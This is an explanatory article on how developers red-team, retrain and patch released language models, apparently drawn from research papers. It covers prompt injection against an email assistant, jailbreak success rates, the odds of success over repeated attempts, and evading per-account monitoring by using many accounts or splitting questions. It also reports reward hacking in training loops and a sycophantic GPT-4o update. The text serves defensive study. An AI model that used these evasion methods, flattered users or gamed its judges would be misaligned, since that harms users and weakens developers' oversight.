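# Keeping released AI models safe: red-teaming, adversarial training and updates after launch

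## What can be changed after a model is released

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever writing it receives. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chatbots, coding tools and other products on these models, and before release they train the models to refuse requests that could lead to serious harm. After release, developers continue this work by attacking their own models to find weaknesses (called red-teaming), retraining them on the attacks that succeed, adjusting the filters around them and occasionally taking a model out of service. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can change it for everyone at once, but it can't do this after putting the model up for download.

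### How a model learns to refuse

The learned part of a model is a long list of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each unit in a network of simple calculating units affects the next. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by over 30 writers, describes how developers set the weights. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network while an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is about as likely to continue a dangerous text as a harmless one.

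Models learn to refuse requests in the next stage, post-training. The developer first trains the base model on examples of good answers written by people or other models. The developer then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, people (or a program trained on people's judgements) score them, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If refusing a request for a weapon scores well, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Most developers add adversarial training, in which they collect attacks that succeed against the model and train it to resist them. Each version of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint.

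Refusal is therefore a learned tendency, stored in the same numerical weights as the model's knowledge of grammar and chemistry. A programmer cannot fix it by correcting a single line of code.

The public uses more than a model's weights. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and software that processes content. Other companies access the model through a programming interface and build their own products on it. A deployer is a person or organisation that runs a model, or builds on one, without having developed it.

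### Why safety at launch does not last

Attackers keep finding jailbreaks, inputs that make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. One crowd-sourced effort that Bengio and colleagues cite gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. In what the same review calls a game of "cat and mouse", developers tend to act after attackers do, because they need specific examples of failure to train against.

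The ways people use a model also change after release. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that people had begun to turn to ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had seen much less of a year before and had not made a focus of its safety work. New connections to the outside world also create risks. Once an assistant can read email, a stranger can try prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in a message so that the assistant acts against its user's wishes.

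Updates can also introduce faults. *MART* (2023), a method in which one model attacks another and both train in turns, assumes that new vulnerabilities may emerge each time the target's weights change. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check.

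### Four places for a fix

The most fundamental thing a developer can change is the model's weights. The developer trains the current checkpoint further, on the attacks that got through and the answers the model should have given, and puts a new checkpoint into service. The fix then applies wherever the new checkpoint runs, but the process is slow. OpenAI reported five major updates to GPT‑4o in about a year, each with new post-training and a round of tests. Those updates concerned personality and helpfulness, so they are only a rough guide to the pace of a safety fix. Post-training needs far less computing than pre-training but a good deal of human labour, and because every behaviour shares the same weights, a change meant for one can disturb another. Returning to an earlier checkpoint, called a rollback, is quicker, but it also brings back that checkpoint's weaknesses. OpenAI's rollback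 in April 2025 took around 24 hours, a pace it chose to keep the service stable.

Safety classifiers sit outside the model and check its inputs and outputs. OpenAI (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, alongside human reviewers. To close a newly found gap, the developer trains the classifier on examples of the new attack or lowers the score at which it blocks. The main model doesn't change, so the developer can skip most of the tests that a new checkpoint needs and can usually release the fix sooner. However, the classifier uses computing power on every request it checks, and it blocks some harmless requests (false positives). In August 2026, SecurityWeek reported an OpenAI estimate that one layer of monitoring used roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. That layer monitored models in training and evaluation rather than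 filtering public traffic, so the estimate is mainly evidence that close checking can take a lot of computing power.

A developer can also change the instructions and limits around the model. The fastest thing to edit is the system prompt, a text that the developer places before every conversation. OpenAI concluded on a Sunday that the new GPT‑4o was misbehaving and changed the prompt late that night. Simon Willison, a programmer who keeps a weblog, published the wording before and after; the earlier prompt had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. An OpenAI employee called the new wording an "antidote", but OpenAI still replaced the weights the next day and later said only that the edit had mitigated much of the harm. A partial fix is about what one should expect, since a prompt only makes some answers more likely and a determined attacker can counteract it. Limits that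 ordinary software enforces are firmer. The developer can cap the number of requests, take away a tool, require a person's consent before an action, or confine the model to a sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), but the product then does less.

Finally, a developer can restrict access to a model. It can close an abuser's account, reserve a risky capability for customers whose identity it has checked, suspend the model for everyone or withdraw it permanently. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) places such measures on a scale that runs up to removing the model from the market and destroying it. Stopping a model takes almost no time technically. OpenAI can halt further output from its research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of a November 2026 OpenAI post. That capability does not cover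 the public service, where deciding to stop is more likely to be the slow part, because honest users lose the model along with the abusers, as they did when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended in 2026. Closing individual accounts does less damage, but it can shut out safety researchers by mistake, and some misuse is hard to detect.

Developers rarely rely on one kind of change alone. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes mitigations for both the model and the system around it, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the usual reason for combining them: if one layer fails, another may prevent the harm, limit it, or alert staff. A prompt or a product limit can also contain a problem during the weeks it takes to produce a new checkpoint.

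### The maintenance cycle

Security teams have long used a repeating routine to handle flaws in ordinary software, and O'Brien and colleagues borrow its process of preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery. For a language model, the day-to-day work is to find a weakness, reproduce it, judge its severity, fix it, check that nothing else broke, release the fix, and watch the model.

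Larch, an invented company, has an assistant that reads a user's email and can send replies. An outside researcher reports that a message with hidden instructions made the assistant forward a private invoice to a stranger. Larch learned of this flaw by luck, but it could also have found it through its own red team, a model that generates attacks automatically, or a standing arrangement with outsiders. OpenAI has such an arrangement with the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that continues to red-team OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from one launch to the next.

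Larch's engineers now repeat the attack 200 times, because a model's answers vary from run to run and one success could be a fluke. It works 62 times, an attack success rate of 31 percent. They also try other wordings and languages to learn whether they have found one bad input or a family of related ones. Research systems automate this step. *ReSI* (2026), short for recursive safety improvement, runs three automated attack methods against the current model and records each attack input *x* with the model's response *y*. It keeps only the pairs for which a test, Unsafe(*x*, *y*), finds a violation, and uses them as material for the next round of training.

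A flaw's severity depends on what it lets an attacker do, how easily, to how many people, and whether anyone is already exploiting it. Larch finds no other victims in its logs. But leaking private mail is serious, so that evening the company adds a product limit that requires the assistant to ask the user before it writes to a new address. Within a week, Larch retrains its classifier on the successful attacks. Meanwhile, a training team starts on a new checkpoint, which takes six weeks.

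The team then tests the new checkpoint against the old attack, which succeeds 4 times in 200, or 2 percent. But the model now declines to summarise harmless emails that contain a phrase such as "please reply by Friday", because it has learned to treat any request inside a message as suspect. The team adds examples of such harmless emails and trains again.

Larch was lucky to have a test that included such emails. OpenAI ran automated evaluations on the flattering GPT‑4o update, gave it to expert testers and tried it on a small number of users. The numbers looked good, though some testers said the model "felt" slightly off. No evaluation in the launch process measured flattery, and OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called wrong. This is a single case reported by the company itself, though the account reflects poorly on the company. It shows a general weakness of the checking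 step, which is that tests miss faults nobody thought to measure.

For the same reason, old attacks are a poor test of a new checkpoint. *Safin-1.5* (2026), which uses the *ReSI* loop, collects new attacks for every version of the model so that they cover weaknesses that earlier updates introduced. It then compares training recipes in small pilot trials, refines the better ones at full scale and picks the update with what it calls a Pareto gate. The name comes from economics, where a Pareto improvement makes something better and nothing worse.

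Larch releases its checkpoint to a small share of users, then to the rest. It keeps the old checkpoint ready for a rollback and monitors the new one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* likewise provides for risk assessment after deployment, drawing partly on post-release monitoring. Three weeks later, Larch's engineers find a variant of the attack in the logs that works in Portuguese, and they start again.

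A developer can run much of this cycle before release. Microsoft did so with Phi‑3, a family of small models. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes a "break-fix" loop in which Microsoft curated safety data, trained and evaluated the model, gave it to an independent red team, and used the team's findings to build the next round of data. Microsoft judged that the repeated rounds mitigated many more risks than a single round of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples) typically can. It then published the weights, after which it could not be sure that later fixes would reach the people running the model.

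### Closed, open-weight and mixed cases

The model in Larch's story is closed, meaning that its weights stay with the developer or its cloud partners and others use it as a service. The developer of a closed model can make a fix in all four places, and a new checkpoint replaces the old one for every user. This holds only while the weights stay secret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they doubt that current data centres could withstand the best-equipped attackers.

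An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. People often call such models "open source", usually inaccurately, since most developers keep back the training data and code. With a downloaded model, a hospital can keep its records on its own machines, and researchers can study the model directly. But nobody can recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Sites such as Hugging Face, where developers publish weights, can take a model down, which stops many casual users from getting it. Those who already have a copy can still use it, and can remove its safeguards by fine-tuning.

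Whoever runs a downloaded copy of a model controls all four places where a fix can be made. That deployer decides whether to install a new checkpoint, whether to use a classifier, what the system prompt contains and who gets an account. The developer can publish a better version and recommend it. A deployer who does not install updates also avoids bad ones, like the one to GPT‑4o.

Many developers, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, both publish a model's weights and run their own service on it. Suppose Larch had done the same. On its own servers, it would still have responded to the email flaw by limiting the product the same evening, adding a classifier within the week and deploying a new checkpoint after six weeks. A law firm that had downloaded the old checkpoint in the spring would have received none of these fixes. If somebody there reads Larch's notice, the firm can install the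 new weights and build its own consent step. Otherwise the flaw stays, and Larch may never learn that the firm uses the model. So when a developer says it has fixed such a model, the fix may cover its own service but not most copies.

### Kinds of evidence

It is harder to establish whether this work makes models safer than to describe how developers do it, and the evidence varies in strength. Mathematical results can show the limits of a certain kind of defence, but only under assumptions that real systems may not meet. Controlled experiments can isolate the effect of one fix, usually on smaller models and against attacks that the researchers chose. Attacks by outside experts on a released system are more realistic, especially when the experts design them with knowledge of the defence, though each test covers only one version at one time. Records of models in use involve real attackers and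 real users, but they lack a comparison group, and much of the information is what companies chose to disclose.

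## What theory says about how far a model can be hardened

Adversarial training has an exact mathematical form, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, worked out for programs that recognise images. A change to a picture that is too slight for a person to notice can make such a program label it wrongly. Mądry and colleagues therefore looked for weights that do well even after an opponent has made the worst permitted change to every picture:

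min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image and y is its correct label. δ (delta) is the opponent's change to the image, and S is the set of allowed changes. In these experiments, S contained every change that altered each pixel by at most a small fixed amount. L is the loss, a number that grows as the program's answer gets worse, and θ (theta) is the program's weights.

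The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. "Max over δ in S" is the attacker's task of finding the permitted change that causes the greatest loss for a program with given weights. E averages this worst-case loss over the images the program is likely to receive. "Min over θ" is the developer's task of choosing the weights that make the average as small as possible. Such problems predate neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues trace them to the statistician Abraham Wald. Training alternates between the two tasks. An algorithm alters each image in small steps that raise the loss, staying inside S, and the developer then trains the program on the altered images.

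If the worst-case loss is close to zero, almost no permitted change fools the program, including changes that nobody has thought of. This guarantee covers only changes in S, and it depends on finding the true maximum loss, which the search might miss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and kept arriving at similar losses. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that they hadn't missed a much worse change. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their best programs still labelled over 89 percent of handwritten digits correctly, but only 46 percent of small colour photographs.

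### Why language is harder

For a chatbot, the set S has no clear boundary. Limiting the opponent to slight changes makes sense for pictures, because a slightly altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. But instructions for making a weapon are harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so any text counts as a permitted attack. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that researchers could still study a narrower problem, such as prompts with a short added phrase, but real attackers would not keep to that limit.

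The loss L is also hard to define. Researchers can check exactly whether a label is wrong, but they have no exact test for whether an answer is harmful. They usually use another language model to judge the answers, which Rando and colleagues call circular. Many judges count anything other than a refusal as a successful attack, even when the answer is useless, and attackers can fool the judge too. A defence that filters answers with a model much like the judge can get a near-perfect score without being much safer.

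The worst attack is also harder to find in text than in images. Pixel values vary smoothly, so an algorithm can work out which small change will raise the loss, but words are discrete. Rando and colleagues reported in early 2025 that human experts still found stronger attacks than automated methods did. Better attacking models could change that, but there would still be no clear limit on which attacks count and no clear test of whether one has succeeded.

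In practice, developers train against a list of known attacks. The list is only part of S, so the worst loss on it cannot exceed the worst loss over all of S and may be far lower. A model that resists every attack on the list may still fail badly on a new one. Training on known attacks may well protect against similar new ones, but how far it does so has to be tested by experiment.

Rando and colleagues also consider two objections to their own pessimism. The first is that preventing jailbreaks might be easier than labelling images, because the model only has to avoid certain outputs, whatever the context. They reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, so it is hard even to define what the model must never produce. The second is that newer models are harder to attack. They accept that this may be true on average, but say that the worst case has barely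 improved and that poor tests make progress hard to measure. Their argument does not prove that a robust model is impossible, but it explains why it would be hard to confirm that someone had built one.

### Arguments that full robustness is out of reach

Other researchers have tried to prove that some attack will always succeed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, one well-behaved (P₊) and one ill-behaved (P₋):

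P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The number α (alpha) is the ill-behaved source's share before the model has read any prompt. Safety training makes α small but, on this account, not zero. A prompt then shifts the shares, because the model tends to continue in the manner of what it has just read. If a sentence is much more typical of the ill-behaved source, the odds move towards that source, on average by a factor of at least e^β, where β (beta) measures how easy the two sources are to tell apart. Repeated multiplication eventually overcomes any starting share above zero. Wolf and colleagues prove that there is a prompt of

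(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its ill-behaved source. Here ε (epsilon) is the gap that remains, on a scale of behaviour from −1 to +1.

The prompt can be short. For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If log 1/α is 18, which gives the ill-behaved source a share of about one in 66 million, β is 5 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of only 4.3 sentences. Making α a million times smaller adds fewer than three sentences. A protective system prompt helps only in rough proportion to its length. β was about five times larger in the safety-trained model than in the base model, so safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

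These results depend on how well the blend describes a real model. The ill-behaved source must stay ill-behaved whatever the prompt, and the two sources must remain distinguishable however long the text grows. When Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2, its behaviour changed at roughly the predicted length. But they could not extract the two sources from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to behave badly, and they tested traits such as agreeableness rather than help with weapons. The theorem does not apply if training removes a behaviour entirely (α = 0) or if the service accepts only prompts shorter than the formula requires, and it does not cover a separate classifier that blocks the answer.

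Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) study such classifiers in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They require a filter to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could reject everything, and they assume that it runs much faster than the model it protects. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but, cryptographers believe, impossible to solve without a long computation. A model with enough time can recover an instruction hidden in such a puzzle, but the faster filter cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. They prove a similar result for filters that check the model's answers, even if those filters have more computing time than the model.

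This shows that no filtering method works for every possible model, but not that a filter must fail for the models people use. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their main proof may be contrived. They reply that weaknesses that seemed contrived have been exploited before. In 2016, one let thieves steal more than $60 million from programs on the Ethereum blockchain. Still, their theorems don't fully support their conclusion that outside filters cannot make a model safe. A developer who knows what its own model can do, and who can give the filter more computing power, is in a better position than the defender in the proof.

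In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made a broader claim, announcing a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is robust against every hostile prompt. NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev had adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 theorem that any fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved.

Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, considers the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt that a policy forbids. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, so the statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. If an automatic checker could prove it for one of them, a short program could search all possible proofs until it found that one, then output x. But for a large n this program would be shorter than n, which contradicts the statement. So there are truths about forbidden prompts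 that the checker can never prove.

But the unprovable statement is about the length of programs, not harm. A filter can block a request for bomb instructions without knowing the shortest program that outputs the request. Vassilev also takes x from the set of prompts that the policy, by his own definition, already blocks, so the proof never identifies a prompt that gets through. A filter that rejects everything is finite and impossible to evade, so a proof that all guardrails fail would need a condition like the one Ball and colleagues impose, that honest users can get through. Vassilev's version for prompts of limited length has the same gap.

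NIST's advice does not depend on the theorem, because language offers countless ways to phrase a request and no company can test every prompt a current model can accept. Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The goal is to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, which a developer can work towards even if the model never becomes fully robust.

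### Repeated attempts

The cost of an attack depends partly on how many times the attacker must try. Suppose that each try succeeds with probability p and that the tries are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the others. All n tries then fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 1 percent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63 percent chance of succeeding. Cutting p to 0.1 percent lowers this to 9.5 percent, but 1,000 tries bring it back to 63 percent. In general, if each try is ten times less likely to succeed, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. If a try costs one cent, the improvement raises the price of a 63 percent chance from $1 to $10. At the 2 percent that Larch reached with its new checkpoint, an attacker has better than even odds after 35 tries.

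The formula applies to one request with a fixed p, but some requests are much harder to get through than others. If half of all harmful requests succeed 2 percent of the time and the other half never do, the average is still 1 percent. An attacker who picks a new request at random for each try has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 tries, as before. But one who picks a single request at random and repeats it has only a 43 percent chance, and more tries can never raise it above 50 percent. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) makes the same distinction, which matters because a person who wants one particular dangerous answer is less likely to succeed than a person who would accept any.

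Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern in data on 159 harmful requests put repeatedly to several leading models. For each request, the chance that every try had failed shrank exponentially, as the formula predicts. For most models, the average of this chance over all requests fell much more slowly, because a few requests were very resistant. The average roughly followed a power law, in which each doubling of the tries cuts it by about the same fraction. The exception was a small Llama model that complied with every request within the number of tries allowed.

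Researchers disagree about what happens as the number of tries grows. In *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026), the outcome depends on the safest cases, and enough tries will break them all if even these have some fixed chance of an unsafe answer. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes that the data follow a clean power law, and argues that growth only appears to speed up late because the datasets are limited in size. A developer who has tested a model with 100 tries should therefore be careful about predicting the result of 100,000.

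Tries can also affect one another. An attacker who learns from failures raises p over time. Within a single conversation p may fall, since in Wolf and colleagues' model each refusal makes the next good answer more likely. Repeating a failed input achieves nothing if the defence always treats it the same way. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) advises against random elements in defences because they give a persistent attacker a fresh chance with each try.

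A company that runs a model as a service can limit an attacker's tries or detect them. Suppose that each try has a probability p of 0.1 percent of succeeding, and that monitoring catches each failed try with a probability of 5 percent, after which the company closes the account. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being caught is p / (p + (1 − p) × 0.05), or about 2 percent, no matter how many tries the attacker is willing to make. With 50 separate accounts, the chance rises to about 63 percent, so the protection depends on how well the company can link accounts that belong to the same attacker.

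The company must also look beyond single messages. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) tested models on 50 difficult and harmful biology questions. When asked directly, OpenAI's GPT-5 got about 1 percent right, mostly because it refused to answer. Attackers who spread each question over several innocent-looking requests got about half right. Brown and colleagues suggest monitoring each user's requests over time, but acknowledge that attackers can get around this by changing accounts.

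None of these limits applies to a downloaded copy. Anyone who has one can try as often as their computers allow, and no one else sees the failures. A p of one in a million would protect a service that stops people after a few dozen tries, but a person with a downloaded copy might reach a million tries by leaving a machine running.

### Why changing the weights is the harder threat

Let H(θ, x) be the harm that a model with weights θ does when given input x. An attacker who controls only the input can reach the largest value of H(θ, x) over all inputs. An attacker who holds the weights can first change them to θ′, within a budget of time and money, and then choose the input. This second attacker can always do at least as much harm as the first, because leaving the weights alone (θ′ = θ) is one of the options. A model that resists tampering by such an attacker must therefore also resist hostile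 inputs, but the converse need not hold.

There is some evidence that changing a model's weights can achieve things that prompting cannot. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that, for certain transformers (the kind of network behind most language models), changing the weights can make the model memorise sets of examples that no added prompt of any length could. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network that had learned to predict tosses of coins with every possible bias. No prompt could adapt it perfectly to a setting with only two kinds of coin, even when the prompt was made of freely adjustable numbers instead of words. Fine-tuning is more flexible because it changes how the network processes its input. These results concern learning in general, and if a model already has dangerous knowledge, a prompt may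 be enough to extract it. Changing the weights helps an attacker most when the developer has tried to remove the knowledge, because the attacker can try to train it back in.

Tampering is also harder to train and test against. In the min-max formula, the inner step would have to find the worst change to the weights as well as the worst input, so each simulated attack would require its own training run. Rando and colleagues note that the space of possible weight changes often has 1,000 times as many dimensions as the space of inputs, and that testers have many more settings that they could get wrong. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) considers exhaustive tests too expensive to run. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that attackers could easily undo even defences designed to resist tampering.

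No model can resist every change, since an attacker with enough data and computing power could replace all the weights. Tamper resistance can therefore only make attacks more expensive. But according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, fine-tuning a model that withstands thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. The defences in a downloaded copy also have to hold against cheaper methods that people invent after its release.

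## Experiments on retraining models against attacks

Researchers can measure the effect of retraining by retraining a copy of a model on attacks, then running the same tests on the copy and the original. Both start from identical weights, so a large difference in results almost certainly comes from the retraining. In most recent experiments, a second language model writes the attacks and improves as the first model learns to resist them. OpenAI uses this kind of loop to harden Atlas, its browser agent.

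### The training loop

Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, describe a version built at Microsoft. It uses an attacker model, a defender (the model that the researchers want to make safer) and a judge model that scores the defender's answers. The loop runs as follows:

1. The researchers draw a batch of harmful requests from a list.
2. For each request, the attacker writes several prompts that might get the defender to comply.
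3. The defender answers each prompt.
4. The judge gives each answer a score A, which is near 0 for a refusal and near 1 for a detailed, harmful answer.
5. An algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights so that its higher-scoring prompts become more likely.
6. After a set number of these updates, the researchers freeze the attacker and train the defender. On harmful requests the defender earns 1 − A. The researchers also mix in harmless requests, on which it earns a score U for being useful.
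7. The researchers freeze the defender and return to step 1, where the attacker now faces a harder target.

The defender's training therefore tries to maximise

E[1 − A] + E[U]

where the first average is over harmful requests and the second over harmless ones. Without the second term, a defender that refused everything would get a perfect score. The loop is a rough version of Mądry and colleagues' min-max formula, with the attacker model in place of a search for the worst possible input. A low A at the end of training shows only that this particular attacker has stopped succeeding.

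Step 5 compares each prompt's score with the scores of other prompts for the same request. The algorithm subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If four prompts score 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the successful one gets about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. If all four get the same low score, each gets zero and the attacker learns nothing. A strong defender could therefore keep a weak attacker from improving, which is a good reason to train the attacker alone first, as Bullwinkel and colleagues do.

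### When the attacker repeats itself

An attacker rewarded for success tends to settle on a few tricks that work. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that their attacker's prompts grew more alike over training, and that two recent techniques meant to prevent this did not solve the problem. They warn that a defender trained against such an attacker may resist those few tricks but stay exposed to others. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the effect, raises the same concern that a repetitive attacker gives the defender a narrower range of failures to learn from.

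Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, looked for where in the loop attacks begin to lose variety. After 12 rounds, an attacker facing a frozen defender had kept about 50 percent of its variety, compared with 89 percent for an attacker whose defender was also learning. Even after an update to the defender, prompts that closely resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so repetition remained effective. Tava concludes that updating the defender delays the loss of variety but does not prevent it, and attributes the loss to a reward that counts only success.

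An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for varied attacks as well as effective ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that Beutel and colleagues (2024) produced attacks that were both effective and varied in this way, but against a defender that did not change. It is still an open question whether this works when both models are learning.

### When the judge is wrong

Both models learn to score well with the judge, including by exploiting its mistakes, which is usually called reward hacking. An attacker can earn a high score by softening a request until the defender answers it, even though the answer is no longer useful for the original aim. *CHASE* (Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by multiplying two scores, one for getting a detailed answer and one for how far the answer fulfils the original request. A prompt that scores 1.0 on detail but 0.1 on the original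 request therefore earns 0.1, whereas averaging the two scores would give it 0.55.

A defender can also earn credit by exploiting the judge's mistakes. Bullwinkel and colleagues give it no credit for answering an English request in text that is more than 30 percent non-Latin letters, because switching languages might otherwise fool the judge.

The choice of judge can greatly change the result. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) normally have their judge pick the better of two answers. When the judge scored each answer separately, training scores looked better but the finished model was worse. Its attack success rate on HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful requests, was 14.1 percent instead of 4.7 percent. A smaller judge also gave higher training scores, which Paulus and colleagues took as a sign that the models were exploiting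 its weaknesses. So developers can't treat rising training scores as proof that a model is safer, and they need a different judge for the final test.

### Three methods from 2024

The 2024 HarmBench paper also introduced R2D2, a model trained against GCG, an automated attack whose prompts contain text that looks like gibberish to a person. Markasserithodi and colleagues criticise the evaluation of R2D2 for using the same attack as its training. A model could do well on such a test by learning to spot gibberish, which would not help against an attack in fluent English.

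Two other methods from that year changed the model's internal calculations to try to protect against attacks that nobody had yet written. In latent adversarial training, researchers disturb the numbers passing through the model's inner layers in ways that encourage bad behaviour, and train the model to behave well anyway. Circuit breakers train the model to divert the internal activity associated with harmful output, so that a harmful answer breaks down even if the model fails to refuse the prompt.

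Paulus and colleagues later tested released Llama 3 models trained with each method. Attacks from HarmBench's fixed list succeeded about 7 percent of the time against both, compared with 25 percent against an ordinary Llama 3.1 model. But both also answered fewer harmless requests that were written to look like jailbreaks. The circuit-breaker model answered 48 percent and the latent-training model 68 percent, compared with 99 percent for the ordinary model. The latent-training model also scored only 15 percent on a reasoning test, compared with 72 percent for the ordinary model. The comparison is inexact because the starting models differed slightly. It also used only attacks from a fixed list, so it does not show how well either method would withstand an attacker who adjusts to it.

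### AdvGame: training both sides at once

Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, updates the attacker and the defender together at every step instead of in turns. For each request, the attacker writes two prompts and the defender answers each of them twice. The judge picks the better answers and the better prompt. A prompt cannot win if it no longer means the same as the original request. Training then makes the models more likely to produce the winners than the losers.

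The attacker also works on harmless requests, where it wins by getting the defender to refuse. This gives the defender practice at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Requiring a refusal also stops the attacker from winning by provoking the defender into writing nonsense.

Paulus and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, for up to 48 hours on 16 specialised chips. The ordinary Llama model refused to write attacks, so they used a copy without safeguards as the attacker. They compared the results with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, an earlier method that uses one set of weights as both attacker and defender. The table gives attack success rates in percent. PAIR, TAP and GCG are automated attacks that search for prompts that work on the specific model being tested.

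| Test | Type | Qwen, original | Qwen, Self-RedTeam | Qwen, AdvGame | Llama, original | Llama, Self-RedTeam | Llama, AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | fixed list | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 | 25.0 | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| WildJailbreak | fixed list | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 | 58.6 | 11.5 | 6.4 |
| DAN | fixed list | 36.3 | 36.3 | 10.3 | 49.3 | 32.3 | 42.0 |
| PAIR | search | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 | 42.5 | 23.7 | 9.1 |
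| TAP | search | 48.8 | 40.3 | 10.0 | 49.0 | 34.5 | 12.8 |
| GCG | search | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 | 42.8 | 25.3 | 24.4 |

Most of these reductions are large, but Llama barely improved on DAN, a collection of jailbreaks that people shared online. GCG still succeeded about a quarter of the time on both models, and on Qwen the older method did slightly better. Paulus and colleagues deliberately trained only against readable text, and they suggest using a separate filter for unreadable text. GCG needs access to a model's weights, so this weakness matters most for open-weight models, whose users can also leave the filter out.

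The retrained models kept their general knowledge and improved on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, but they refused more harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. Qwen went from answering all of these requests to answering 94 percent, and Llama fell from 99 to 70 percent. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's drop to its weaker attacker, which they think did not produce enough difficult harmless requests to learn from, but they did not test this explanation.

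Attack success rates need to be read alongside a measure of usefulness, as another version of AdvGame shows. This version used GRPO, the score-based training algorithm in Bullwinkel and colleagues' loop. On Llama, it cut GCG's success rate to 9 percent and DAN's to 0.3 percent, far lower than the main version did. But the model then answered only 46 percent of the harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks, and its Arena-Hard score fell from 33.6 to 20.7. Paulus and colleagues found GRPO unstable, while Bullwinkel and colleagues report that it can match other methods on safety and preserve general usefulness if researchers train in stages and keep the different rewards separate. The two groups may not disagree by much, since Paulus and colleagues accept that better settings might help.

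In an experiment with AdvGame, Paulus and colleagues found that training Qwen against an improving attacker helped, but keeping the training stable helped much more. When the attacker learned the right output format but never got better at attacking, attack success on WildJailbreak still fell from 69.6 to 16.6 percent. Letting the attacker improve brought it down to 8.5 percent. On HarmBench, the rates with the fixed and improving attackers were 5.1 and 4.7 percent. AdvGame normally generates its training examples with a running average of recent weights, which smooths out sudden changes. When the researchers used the latest weights instead, attack success on WildJailbreak was 49.5 percent.

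*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) reports similar gains against attacks spread over several conversation turns. The trained Qwen defender reduced attack success by 68.3 percent on one outside set of requests and 52.6 percent on another. But these tests used the untrained attacker, and the trained one would probably have succeeded more often.

### CHASE: resisting unfamiliar attacks

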